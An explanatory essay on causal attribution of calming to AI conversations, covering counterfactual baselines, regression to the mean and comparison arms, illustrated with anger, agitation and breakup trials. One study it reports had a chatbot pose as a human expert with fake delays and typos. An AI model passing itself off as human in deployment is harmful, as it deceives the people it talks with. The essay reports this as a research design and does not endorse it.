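# Attributing a counterpart's calming to an AI system's conduct

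## Why a calmer counterpart is not yet evidence that the AI helped

AI systems now talk with people who are angry or distressed, or advise the humans who talk with them. The angry or distressed person is the counterpart, and calming is a measured fall in that anger or distress. When a counterpart ends a conversation calmer than they began it, the AI may not have caused the whole difference. Attribution means separating the part the AI caused from the part that would have happened anyway.

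A customer whose parcel has not arrived rates her anger at 8 out of 10 before a chat with the company's AI system and at 4 after it. The AI's effect is the difference between that 4 and the score she would have given at the same moment had the AI not acted as it did. This hypothetical score is the counterfactual baseline. If the baseline is 7, the AI lowered her anger by three points. If it is 4, the AI had no effect on her anger, and if it is 2, the AI left her angrier than she would otherwise have been. Her two ratings are compatible with all three baselines, so they cannot show on their own whether the AI helped.

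### The score that nobody observes

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this idea a notation that statisticians still use. Call the customer *u*, the AI chat *t* (the treatment) and whatever she would have had instead *c* (the control). Each option has a potential outcome attached to it, Y_t(u) and Y_c(u), and the effect of the chat on her is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Holland insists that the effect of a cause, *t*, is always relative to another cause, *c*, so "without the AI" is incomplete unless we specify what takes the AI's place. It could be an hour of silence, a human agent, or the same AI under different instructions. Each alternative gives a different baseline, and the AI may help relative to one and do harm relative to another.

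The customer either has the chat or does not, so nobody can observe both Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) for her, and therefore nobody can observe the chat's effect on her. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his illustrations is a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The test in June gives the child's score under that programme, but the score under the other programme never exists.

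People often draw causal conclusions about single cases, and they are often right to. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on does not need a control group. Holland points out that this person assumes the room would have stayed dark if left alone (he calls this temporal stability) and that the earlier darkness did not change how the lamp responds later. If the light had been flickering by itself all evening, the inference would fail. A before-and-after comparison of anger relies on the same assumptions. It uses the starting score of 8 as the counterfactual baseline, which is correct only if the customer would have stayed at 8. There are at least four reasons to doubt that she would have.

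### Four rival explanations

Natural cooling-off is the average decline of anger or distress over time when nobody intervenes. *Embedding Research on Emotion Duration in a Network Model* reviews how psychologists once thought emotions lasted a few seconds, until later studies found that episodes often last minutes or hours. In *Which emotions last longest and why*, Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014) asked 233 high school students to recall recent emotional episodes and say how long each had lasted. The median was two hours for students told that an emotion ends when they first stop feeling it, and five hours for those told that it ends with full recovery. These figures are only a rough guide, because they rely on teenagers' memories and include pleasant emotions as well as anger. They do suggest that the time between two measurements of a person's mood matters a great deal. A ten-minute chat covers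 only a small part of a typical episode, but a survey sent the next morning will find many people calm whatever the AI wrote.

People cool off with time on average, but not in every case. *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper* cites earlier findings that people who write about a provocation while reliving it can stay as angry as they were or get angrier. Without the AI, such a person might have ended up angrier than they started. If so, a before-and-after comparison would understate how much the AI helped.

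Regression to the mean comes from how the analyst selects people. People selected for an extreme score will tend to give a less extreme one next time, even without an intervention. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that a score has temporary components as well as lasting ones. The customer's 8 may reflect an irritable disposition and a lost parcel, but also a bad night's sleep or a careless click on the rating scale. A group selected for scoring 8 will include a disproportionate number of people whose scores were raised by temporary components, and those components will mostly not recur.

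*Errors of Measurement* (Bland, 2017) shows regression to the mean where no real change could have taken place. Two classmates each took the pulse of 185 students during one practical class, and both sets of readings averaged about 73 beats per minute. Among students whose first reading fell between 55 and 65, the second averaged 66.2, closer to the overall average, although nobody had treated them for a slow pulse. Likewise, when doctors select patients for high blood pressure, the group's average will drop at the next visit, with or without a drug.

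Temperament is the counterpart's stable disposition to stay angry or calm down, whoever they talk to. According to the review of emotion duration, negative episodes last longer in people high in neuroticism (a lasting tendency towards negative feeling) or rumination (going over the event again and again), and are shorter in people who habitually reinterpret what happened to them. People high in trait anger also stay angry for longer after a provocation, according to the anger experiment's report. Two customers can therefore start at 8, read the same messages and finish far apart because one of them gets over things more quickly.

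The topic of the complaint also affects how long a customer stays angry. Earlier studies summarised in *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions* found that emotions last longer when the event that caused them matters more to the person. Verduyn and Lavrijsen found the same pattern when they compared different emotions. The importance of the triggering event and the amount of rumination together accounted for 43 percent of the differences in duration, or 13 percent after they also allowed for intensity. These figures cover differences between emotions, such as sadness and irritation, rather than between angry customers, so they support the point about customers only indirectly. Still, it would be surprising if a late parcel and a wrongly refused insurance claim kept people angry for equally long.

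A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out any of the four explanations. Subtracting the starting score removes the person's usual level of anger, since a habitually cross customer is cross in both readings. It does not account for how fast that person calms down, how quickly that sort of grievance fades, cooling-off, or regression to the mean. *Effectiveness of Emotion‐Focused Therapy for Self‐Criticism*, a meta-analysis that pools many before-and-after results, lists spontaneous remission, natural recovery and the passage of time among the factors such designs fail to control for.

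### Splitting a four-point fall

Regression to the mean is easy to calculate once a few numbers are in hand. Trochim, in *Regression to the Mean*, gives the formula

percentage of regression = 100 × (1 − r),

where *r* is the correlation between the two readings across the whole population. With a perfect correlation there is no regression. With r = 0.5 a group selected for its extreme scores moves half of the way back to the population mean, and with r = 0 it moves the whole way.

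Suppose that everyone who opens a chat with the parcel company is scored, that the average starting score is 4, and that two readings of the same people correlate at 0.5. The company looks only at customers who started at 8. Their scores are four points above the mean, so the best forecast for their next reading is 6, even with no AI involved. Now suppose that the whole population also cools by one point between the readings. The forecast for the selected group then drops to 5. If the group actually averages 4 after the chat, two points of its four-point fall are regression to the mean, one is general cooling, and one is left to attribute to the AI.

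The two deductions are separate and should be added together. Trochim illustrates this with a test-score example that has the same structure. A group averaging 30 in a population averaging 50 should average 40 on the second test when r = 0.5, even if its members have learned nothing. If everyone in the population also gains 15 points between tests, the group should average 55. Of that 25-point rise, 15 points are the general gain and 10 are regression to the mean.

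The one point left for the AI depends on a correlation that the example assumed. The meta-analysis on self-criticism cites a median correlation of 0.59 between readings before and after treatment, across 811 studies, and mentions that other meta-analysts have assumed 0.7 to 0.75. Those figures come from clinical research. Two anger ratings taken ten minutes apart might correlate more closely, or less closely if the rating is a single hurried click. The number of points left for the AI varies a good deal within this range.

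| Correlation between readings | Points of regression | Points of cooling | Points left for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.59 | 1.64 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.8 |

The simple formula also assumes that scores are as spread out at the second reading as at the first. In general, the slope is r multiplied by the ratio of the later standard deviation to the earlier one. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives the example of parents' and children's heights, where r = 0.5 and standard deviations of 2 and 2.8 inches give a slope of 0.7. Anger scores could well become less spread out instead, bunching near the bottom of the scale as people calm down. If the later spread were half the earlier one, the slope would be 0.25. The forecast for customers who started at 8 would then be 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4, which would mean the AI had contributed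 nothing.

The topic of a conversation affects the forecast because it determines which population the customer is compared with. Suppose that customers with a billing dispute start at an average of 6 and customers with a forgotten password at an average of 2. The correlation is still 0.5, and both groups have the same spread and cool by one point on average. The forecast for a customer who starts at 8 is then 6 if she has a billing dispute and 4 if she has forgotten her password. If she ends at 4, two points could be credited to the AI in the first case and none in the second.

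All of this arithmetic applies to groups. Trochim states that regression to the mean does not determine which way any individual's score will move, and that some members of an extreme group will become more extreme. The AI may have caused all of the calming in the customer with the missing parcel, or none of it.

Selecting conversations by how they ended causes the same distortion in reverse. If a company picks out the conversations that ended most calmly, perhaps for a report on how well the AI is doing, it will find that those customers calmed down a lot. With the numbers from the first example, people who finish at 0 will have started at about 2.5 on average, a fall of 2.5 points compared with 1 point for the whole population. The extra 1.5 points would appear even if no AI had been involved. Trochim describes evaluators who do this with their "success stories".

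### What random assignment supplies

Estimating the counterfactual baseline from a formula requires a correlation, a rate of cooling, a ratio of spreads and the right population, and an error in any of them makes the estimate of the AI's effect wrong. Random assignment requires none of the four. Suppose a coin flip assigns each customer who starts at 8 to either the AI chat or a comparison arm, a group that receives something else. Because the assignment doesn't depend on temper or grievance, with enough customers both arms will contain about the same share of quick forgivers, billing disputes and people who scored 8 because they had slept badly. Both arms will therefore regress and cool on their own to the same extent. If the comparison arm finishes at 5 and the AI arm at 4, the AI's average effect is one point.

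In Holland's terms, the average effect is the mean of Y_t over everyone minus the mean of Y_c over everyone. But we observe Y_t only for people who got the treatment and Y_c only for those who did not. Randomization makes assignment independent of both potential outcomes, so each group's mean can stand in for the mean over everyone. Without randomization, and assuming for simplicity that the effect is the same for everybody, the observed difference between the groups equals the true effect plus the difference that would have existed if neither group had been treated. If a company sends its angriest callers to human agents and the rest to the AI, the AI will look good even if it has no effect, because its callers were less angry to begin with.

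Psychotherapy research gives an idea of how far before-and-after comparisons can diverge from comparisons between groups. *Work-focused cognitive behavioural therapy for common mental disorders*, a meta-analysis, reports effects as *g*, a difference in units of standard deviation. Patients' symptoms improved by 1.04 from before treatment to after it, but the difference between treated patients and comparison groups was 0.28. At follow-up, the treated patients had kept their gains (1.09), but their advantage over the comparison groups had shrunk to 0.11. The two kinds of estimate do not come from exactly the same studies, and many comparison groups in this kind of research receive some care, so the gap between 1.04 and 0.28 is not all spontaneous recovery.

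Untreated people also improve. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* pooled the control conditions of 280 trials and found an average improvement of 0.51, with 0.64 for people who received usual care and 0.37 for people on a waiting list. The waiting-list figure is closest to what happens without intervention. It probably combines natural recovery with regression to the mean, since people tend to enter depression trials when they are doing badly. Depression over weeks differs from anger over minutes, so these effect sizes don't apply to a customer chat. But in both cases, a large before-and-after improvement can be mistaken for a large effect of the intervention.

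Even in a randomized trial, one arm can start slightly angrier by chance, which can mislead the analyst. If the AI arm starts at 8.2 and the comparison arm at 7.8, and the AI has no effect, the earlier numbers imply that the arms will finish at about 5.1 and 4.9. Comparing the final scores then makes the AI look harmful by 0.2 points, while comparing the falls (3.1 against 2.9) makes it look helpful by the same amount. Bland recommends comparing the later scores while adjusting for the starting score in a regression model, which in this case correctly gives an effect of zero. He also advises that a study that admits people because they scored above a cutoff should take a second starting reading and use that one in the analysis.

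Random assignment does not reveal the AI's effect on any one person. The average effect in the trial would be one point whether the AI calmed every customer by one point or calmed half of them by four points and left the other half two points angrier than they would have been. Holland says that when effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to a particular individual, however carefully it has been estimated. The average applies to each individual only if the effect is the same for everyone. Researchers can partly test this by estimating the effect separately in subgroups. If the estimates for billing disputes and lost passwords differ, the effect is not constant. If they agree, the effect may still vary within each group, so any firmer claim about a single customer requires bounds or further assumptions.

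### Which effect, and on which measure

An AI system's policy is the rule that determines its next message from the conversation so far. The policy effect is the average difference in outcome between deploying one policy and deploying another, or none. The message effect is the difference that one message makes with the conversation up to that point held fixed. Both definitions follow *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026), which also distinguishes several other effects. Randomly assigning customers to systems identifies only the policy effect, because customers' replies influence the system's later messages. In the paper's example, a therapist and an internet troll are both randomly assigned the same rude chatbot. The therapist soon steers the exchange towards civility, while the troll replies with an insult and the conversation escalates. The chatbot's fifth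 message is not randomly assigned, since it depends partly on who was typing. Comparing customers who received an apology halfway through with customers who did not is therefore confounded by temperament.

The size of any of these effects also depends on how the researcher measures calm. The usual options are to ask the counterpart, score their messages, or look at what they do afterwards, and these can give different results. Our customer might tick 4 on the closing survey just to close the window. Her last messages might be polite because the chat was polite, and she might still dispute the charge with her bank the next morning. The measures also differ in how strongly successive readings correlate, and therefore in how much regression to expect. If a score based on one short message correlates with the next at only 0.3, then by the table above, regression alone accounts for 2.8 points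 of her four-point fall.

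## An anger experiment in which every group calmed down

In *Managing Anger*, a working paper from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Li and Shih randomly assigned more than a thousand people to one of four versions of a conversation with an AI system. All four groups finished calmer than they started. Comparing the groups can show which version calmed people more, but not how much of the calming any conversation caused, because no group went without one.

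Li and Shih recruited employed adults in the United States and asked each to describe, in at least 80 words, a recent incident at work that had made them angry. Participants then answered a single question, "Think about your recalled incident, to what extent do you feel angry?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Their description became the opening message to a discussion partner. They exchanged five rounds of messages with the partner, could continue if they wanted, and then answered the same question again.

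The partner was always OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Li and Shih instructed it to use cognitive reappraisal, which means helping someone feel differently about an event by interpreting it differently. For example, a colleague who was rude may have personal troubles. They told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that she was Emily Carter, an expert in emotion regulation, for whom they had invented a LinkedIn profile. Under each label, about half the participants got a chatbot that was also instructed to validate their emotions by naming the feeling, accepting it as legitimate and claiming to share it. To make the human label believable, the chatbot waited 30 to 50 seconds before each reply and made occasional typos.

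Among the 1,208 people in the analysis, average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10. With the AI label, it fell by 0.92 points without validation and 1.18 points with it. With the human label, it fell by 1.24 and 1.49 points, respectively.

### What the four groups identify

Validation increased the fall in anger by 0.26 points when the partner was labeled an AI and by 0.25 when the partner was labeled human. Believing that the partner was human increased the fall by 0.32 points without validation and by 0.31 with it. Li and Shih randomly assigned people to the groups, so natural cooling-off cannot explain these differences.

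The evidence for an effect of validation is weaker than the evidence for an effect of the label. Under the AI label, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of validation (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) runs from 0.02 to 0.49, so it barely excludes zero. On a broader questionnaire about negative emotions, validation made no statistically significant difference under the AI label, but the human label did. When asked, only 61.7 percent of participants in the validation groups recognised that their partner had validated their emotions, so the instruction may have had a weaker effect than validation that everyone noticed.

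None of these comparisons explains why even the least successful group calmed down by 0.92 points, because every group had a conversation. The table calculates how much calming each version would have caused under different assumptions about how a group without one would have changed.

| Assumed fall with no conversation | AI label, no validation | AI label, validation | Human label, no validation | Human label, validation |
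|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 1.2 | −0.28 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The experiment measured the differences between the columns, which are the same in every row. The levels depend entirely on the assumption. Under the assumption in the bottom row, the AI that offered plain reappraisal slowed people's recovery.

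Li and Shih treat the overall drop in negative emotion as support for the effectiveness of the interaction, which is a causal reading of a before-and-after comparison. The university's own summary, UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger*, makes a slightly stronger claim, that validation "made the technology an effective tool for de-escalating workplace tension". The experiment supports the narrower claim that a validating chatbot beat a plain one by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The summary also attributes the largest drop to a human who validated the participant's experience, although it explains elsewhere that every participant talked to an AI.

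### The people who did not believe in Emily Carter

Li and Shih dropped 87 participants from the human-labelled groups, about 12 percent, for not believing that their partner was human. Participants in the AI-labelled groups were not deceived about their partner, so equally suspicious people stayed in those groups. The exclusion therefore made the groups somewhat less alike than random assignment had made them.

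The exclusion probably makes the human label look more calming than it was. People unmoved by the conversation have more reason to suspect a machine, so the human-labelled groups may have lost a disproportionate number of the participants who calmed down least. Li and Shih present their exclusion rate as an improvement on earlier work, in which about 21 percent of participants disbelieved the label. It is an improvement, but the bias depends on how the excluded participants differed from the rest as well as on how many there were.

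Suppose the 87 missing people were split evenly between the two human-labelled groups. Without validation, the label effect was 0.32 points. If the missing people had calmed by 0.92 points on average, like the AI-labelled group, including them would reduce the effect to 0.28. If they had not calmed at all, it would fall to 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero with groups of this size. The effect would disappear only if they had finished about 1.4 points angrier than they started, which seems unlikely. So the human label probably did help, though perhaps by less than the published figure.

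The comparison between labels has a further problem. Li and Shih expected to lose people from the human-labelled groups, so they recruited 161 extra participants and randomized them only between those two groups. Chance decided whether these recruits got validation, but all of them got the human label. If they differed from the other participants, some of that difference ends up in the label effect. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two AI-labelled groups, so the estimate of 0.26 points for validation is less open to bias than the estimate for the label, though it is also less precise.

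### Angry people left alone

Other anger experiments have included the kind of group that Li and Shih lacked. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), Bushman angered 600 college students by returning their essays with terrible marks from a fictitious reader, who called each essay one of the worst they had seen. He then randomly assigned the students to three groups of 200. One group hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them. Another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The third sat quietly for two minutes, supposedly while the experimenter fixed a computer.

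The students then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of 15 adjectives, such as "angry" and "furious", described them at that moment, so totals could range from 15 to 75. The average total was 26.25 for those who had sat quietly, 27.32 for those who had thought about fitness, and 29.78 for those who had thought about the insult. The insult group was significantly angrier than each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. It was also more aggressive than the quiet group when Bushman let the students blast their supposed critic with noise.

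Doing nothing therefore worked at least as well as either activity. This matters for Li and Shih's missing group because it shows that an activity people use to deal with their anger can leave them angrier than doing nothing would. If Bushman had studied only the students who dwelt on the insult, and measured their anger before and after, he might still have seen it fall and credited the punching bag. Talking to an AI about a grievance also keeps the grievance in mind, although the AI in Li and Shih's experiment was meant to change how people saw it.

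However, Bushman's experiment does not show how quickly anger fades on its own, because he measured it only once, after the two minutes were over. For half the students, this was also after the noise task. The quiet group's score of 26.25 averages 1.75 per adjective, between "very slightly or not at all" and "a little". These students may have been furious and cooled quickly, or the insult may never have made most of them very angry.

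An older experiment that Bushman describes also lacks a starting score. In 1959, Hornberger had an accomplice insult participants, then had half of them hammer nails for ten minutes while the other half did not. Those who hammered were more hostile towards the accomplice afterwards. Experiments on venting don't need a starting score because they are designed to show which group ends up angrier, and with random assignment, one measurement at the end is enough for that. To estimate how fast people calm down when left alone, a researcher needs at least two readings from the group left alone.

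### Agitated patients on a placebo

Drug trials do take repeated readings. The two SERENITY trials tested a film containing the sedative dexmedetomidine, which acutely agitated patients dissolve under the tongue. Staff rated each patient on tension, hostility, excitement, uncooperativeness and poor impulse control, giving a total between 5 (no agitation) and 35 (extremely severe). *Sublingual Dexmedetomidine for the Treatment of Acute Agitation in Adults With Schizophrenia* (Citrome, Preskorn and Lauriello, 2022) reports on 380 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. Their average starting score was 17.6. Two hours later it had fallen by 10.3 points on the higher dose, 8.5 on the lower dose and 4.8 on a placebo film.

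*Effect of Sublingual Dexmedetomidine vs Placebo on Acute Agitation* (Preskorn, Zeller and colleagues, 2022) reports the same comparison in 380 adults with bipolar disorder, with almost the same results. The average score started at 18.0 and fell by 10.4 and 9.0 points in the two drug groups and by 4.9 points in the placebo group. In both trials, scores fell about half as much on placebo as on the drug. A doctor who saw only patients on dexmedetomidine and credited it with all of their calming would estimate its effect at roughly double its true size.

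The placebo response was also large when measured by the share of people who improved substantially. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that agitation scores fell by at least 40 percent in 46 percent of the placebo group in the bipolar trial, compared with 77 percent of the lower-dose group and 90.5 percent of the higher-dose group. If a company counted an AI conversation as successful when the customer's anger fell by at least 40 percent, it could in principle report a success rate near one half for a system that did nothing.

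The 4.8 and 4.9 points don't measure natural cooling-off alone, though, because patients in a placebo group still receive care. The patients in the schizophrenia trial were in hospital or in a research unit under medical supervision. They took a mint-flavoured film, which had a two-in-three chance of containing the drug, while a member of staff watched. Staff then rated them seven times in two hours. Citrome and colleagues point out that the recommended first treatment for acute agitation, before any drug, is to talk to the patient and manage the surroundings. A quiet unit with attentive staff gives everyone in the trial some of that treatment, including the placebo group. Expecting relief may also help.

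Regression to the mean also contributes to the fall in the placebo group's scores, because patients could enter the schizophrenia trial only if they scored at least 14 both at screening and just before the dose. The second reading could not serve as the separate starting score that Bland recommends, because it was also a condition of entry.

Investigators could give patients a second film if their agitation persisted, and could give lorazepam, another sedative, at any time. These rules had little effect on the two-hour scores, because the second film came only after two hours and just one placebo patient received lorazepam. They matter for later scores, because by the end of the episode more than a fifth of the placebo group had taken further films and received the attention that came with them.

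### Wards where staff had no training

People who are left alone do not always improve, at least when researchers measure a whole institution. *Effectiveness of De-Escalation in Reducing Aggression and Coercion in Acute Psychiatric Units* (Celofiga, Kores Plesnicar and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in all six of Slovenia's psychiatric hospitals. The researchers counted aggressive incidents for five months in 2018, then randomly chose some hospitals to receive 16 hours of staff training in de-escalation, the use of words and body language to calm an agitated person. The other hospitals carried on as usual. The researchers counted again in the same five months of 2019.

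On the control wards, the rate of aggressive incidents rose 14.2 percent, from 2.99 to 3.41 per 100 treatment days, and the rate of severe incidents rose 19.9 percent. On the wards with trained staff, the overall rate fell 69.4 percent, and in 2019 it was 73 percent below that of the control wards. Because the rate rose on the control wards, a before-and-after comparison of the trained wards alone would have understated the benefit of training.

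The rise on the control wards is less dramatic than the percentages make it look. The number of incidents barely changed, from 481 to 486, but the rate went up because patients spent fewer days on those wards in the second period. With only six hospitals, one bad year in one of them could also change the average considerably. The effect of training is much too large to dismiss for these reasons. However, it was measured from reports by ward staff, who knew whether they had been trained, though Celofiga and colleagues visited regularly and checked the forms against the hospitals' separate incident records.

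The results from the control wards and the placebo groups are compatible, because the first count incidents on a ward and the second track each patient's agitation. An agitated patient may calm down within two hours while the ward has as many incidents as the year before, since new patients keep arriving and the same patient can become agitated again. A company has the same choice of measure, since each angry customer may cool off by evening while at least as many angry customers write in the next day.

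### Why these rates cannot be subtracted from the UCLA falls

A placebo group's fall can't be reliably converted to a seven-point scale and subtracted from Li and Shih's results. In the schizophrenia trial, the placebo group's score fell 4.8 points, or 38 percent of the distance from the average starting score to the bottom of the scale. Li and Shih's participants started at 5.31, which is 4.31 points above the bottom of their scale, and 38 percent of that is 1.64 points. Subtracting 1.64 from the 1.18-point fall with the validating AI would imply that the AI left people almost half a point angrier than they would have been without it.

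But the placebo patients had two hours to calm down, and the chat was much shorter. If the chat took ten minutes and anger falls at a steady rate, the deduction shrinks to 0.14 points, and the AI gets credit for 1.04. The same trial data can make the chatbot look harmful or very helpful, depending only on what we assume about how anger falls over time.

Adjusting for time would not make the two measurements equivalent. In the SERENITY trials, staff rated the behaviour of patients in a psychiatric crisis, and only one of the five items was hostility. Li and Shih's participants rated their own feelings about something that had happened at work. Subtracting a placebo response would also remove too much if the conversation is being compared with silence. Li and Shih introduced every partner as an expert in emotion regulation, so some participants probably felt better, or said they did, because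 they expected help. A group that sat in silence would not have expected help, so any calming that came from that expectation would count as an effect of the conversation.

The UCLA procedure suggests more about the missing group than the rates from other studies do. Participants gave their first rating straight after writing at least 80 words about the incident. Writing will have stirred up their anger, and some of that should fade once they turn to something else, even without a conversation. But the second question asked them to think about the incident again, and they had still been angry about it when the study began. The students whom Verduyn and Lavrijsen surveyed also remembered emotional episodes that typically lasted for hours. A fall of between zero and half a point seems plausible, which by the table above would leave between 0.68 and 1.18 points for the validating AI. This is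 a guess, and none of these studies rules out a fall of 0.92 points or more. The study could have measured the fall by having a fifth group write about an incident and answer the same question twice, with an equally long wait in between and no conversation.

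## A breakup chatbot and the choice of comparison arm

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested overit, a chatbot that helps people reinterpret a romantic breakup, on 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Unlike Li and Shih's study, it included a group that had no conversation. Everyone downloaded an app and filled in the Breakup Distress Scale, a 16-item questionnaire. Menzel and colleagues randomly assigned 121 participants to a conversation with overit, which typically took about 20 minutes, and the other 133 to surveys alone. They had registered their main analysis before seeing the results.

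overit runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It begins by asking for the story of the breakup and looks for a belief the person has drawn from it, such as not being good enough. It then questions the evidence for that belief, suggests other explanations of what happened, and asks what has changed in the person's thinking.

The two groups started with almost the same average distress, 35.3 points with overit and 36.0 without it. The table shows how much distress fell among people who answered again.

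| Time since the session | Fall with overit | Fall with surveys only | Difference | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 | 5.55 | 0.70 |
| About 1 month | 9.84 | 7.26 | 2.58 | 0.26 |

A before-and-after comparison at seven days would credit overit with the whole 9.23-point fall in distress. The survey-only group suggests that about two-fifths of that fall would have happened anyway. Counting the people who improved would mislead in the same way. After a week, 84.8 percent of overit's users were less distressed than at the start, but so were 68.5 percent of the survey-only group.

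The main estimate in the registered analysis is an interaction, which here means the change in one group minus the change in the other:

B = (later score − starting score, with overit) − (later score − starting score, surveys only).

Menzel and colleagues estimate B at −5.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −7.69 to −3.03. This differs slightly from the 5.55 in the table because their model also uses the starting scores of people who never came back.

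The standardized difference of 0.70 is the 5.55-point difference divided by the spread of the individual falls, which is about 8 points. Dividing by the spread of the starting scores instead, about 11 points, would give 0.51. Menzel and colleagues compare their 0.70 with pooled effects of 0.34 and 0.25 from reviews of other brief or digital treatments. They warn that small trials with inactive control groups tend to overestimate effects. The choice of divisor is another reason to give little weight to the gap between their figure and the pooled ones.

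About a third of the participants did not answer at seven days, 34.7 percent with overit and 30.8 percent without. The rates are similar, but different kinds of people may have left each group. If the missing overit users improved by only 3.68 points, like the survey-only group, the average fall with overit would be 7.30 and its advantage would shrink to 3.62. If they had not improved at all, the advantage would be 2.35. To cancel it, they would need to have become nearly 7 points more distressed, assuming the people missing from the other group resembled those who stayed. So dropout could have exaggerated the effect a good deal, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

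At one month, overit's before-and-after result looks slightly better than it did at one week, but its advantage over the surveys has halved because the people who had no conversation were catching up. Menzel and colleagues' model estimates the one-month advantage at 2.92 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 5.31. They suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing the end result. If so, the AI's effect depends on when someone measures it and may eventually be zero. They did not preregister this follow-up, and they invited only people who had completed the first day's closing survey.

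### What the survey-only arm leaves in

Comparison with the survey-only arm removes natural cooling-off and regression to the mean from the estimate. Menzel and colleagues describe the survey-only group's improvement as natural recovery, but the timing suggests another contribution. The average breakup had happened 17.8 months earlier, but the group's distress fell by 3.68 points in the first week, about half a point a day, and then by less than a tenth of a point a day until the one-month questionnaire. People don't usually start recovering several times faster in the week they join a study. They may be more likely to join a breakup study during a bad week, which would produce regression to the mean. They may also answer a questionnaire more mildly the second time. The comparison subtracts all of these effects, whatever their proportions.

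The comparison doesn't subtract the effects of simply having a conversation. Users of overit spent 20 minutes on the breakup, put it into words, received sympathetic attention and had a reason to expect relief. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that any of these might have helped without the questioning of beliefs that the chatbot was designed to do.

The app also showed overit's users their distress as a "breakup recovery score" from 0 to 100, which the other group never saw. Menzel and colleagues argue that the score cannot explain the whole effect, because distress did not rebound at one month, when the questionnaire came from outside the app and displayed no score. Their argument is reasonable, but overit's advantage had halved by then, so the score may still have contributed to the seven-day result.

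The effect of expectation is hard to subtract because its direction is uncertain. People who hope for relief may report it, but Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue that low expectations of an AI's capacity for emotion can make its support more effective after a minor upset. Some participants also gave generous ratings regardless of what they received. When asked on a scale from 0 to 10 whether they would recommend their app, the survey-only group gave an average of 5.80, even though the app had done little but ask them questions. The average among overit's users was 7.92.

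Menzel and colleagues tried to identify what made overit work by asking everyone whether they had experienced a sudden insight. Assignment to overit raised the share who said yes by 44 percentage points, and people who said yes improved by 4.03 points more than others in the same group. Multiplying the two gives 1.77 points, about a third of the effect. But the researchers did not randomly assign insights. People who recover quickly by temperament may also be more likely to report one, in which case the calculation would count some of the effect of temperament as an effect of insight. A comparison arm that offers the same attention without the reinterpretation would be a better test.

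### A conversation about cats and dogs

A study can hold the experience of chatting constant by giving the comparison arm an AI conversation on an unrelated topic. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts*, a study of conspiracy beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it 50 or higher, the kind of selection that produces regression to the mean. In the second experiment, with 903 people in the analysis, some participants then talked with an AI that argued against the theory, while others talked with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system.

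Confidence fell by 14.6 points after the arguments and by 1.4 after the unrelated conversations. Costello and colleagues conclude that regression to the mean does not account for the effect. Regression, a second rating and about ten minutes of pleasant chat could together explain roughly 1.4 of the 14.6 points at most.

An unrelated conversation works well as a control here because talking about cats gives nobody a reason to doubt a conspiracy theory. It may well make an angry person less angry. While the parcel customer is describing her dog, she isn't going over the missing parcel. If a trial compares the complaint chat with the dog chat, it subtracts whatever relief the distraction gave her, although the complaint chat would have occupied her too. The whole effect of talking to the AI has two parts:

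(no chat − AI chat) = (no chat − unrelated chat) + (unrelated chat − AI chat),

where each term is the average anger at the end. Suppose that customers finish at 7 if left alone, at 5.5 after an unrelated chat and at 4 after the complaint chat. The AI lowers anger by 3 points, but a trial with only the last two groups would find 1.5.

How much distraction helps depends on what people would otherwise do. It helped Bushman's students more than dwelling on the insult did, but no more than sitting quietly. The error can also favor the complaint chat. A chatbot that talks about dogs may infuriate a customer whose parcel is missing, which would make the complaint chat seem more calming than it is.

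Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, give some evidence that talking about an unrelated topic can have its own effect. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI about personal and emotional topics or to debate government policy with it, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The emotional group ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 standard deviations. This could mean that the emotional conversations did harm or that the policy debates did good. To help tell which, they compared both groups with people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. The emotional group's health was about the same as theirs, and the policy group's was better. People were not randomly assigned between the two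 studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it is right, a researcher who treated the policy debates as a neutral control would have wrongly concluded that the emotional conversations did harm.

The same uncertainty affects *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most received advice about their health, careers or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. The advice temporarily lowered well-being, but two to three weeks later the groups did not differ. According to the paper's full title, the advice does not improve well-being, but the trial supports only the more careful wording in the abstract, that advice brought no additional benefit over casual conversation. Without a group that had no chat, we can't tell whether both kinds of conversation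 helped or neither did.

### The same topic without the persuasion

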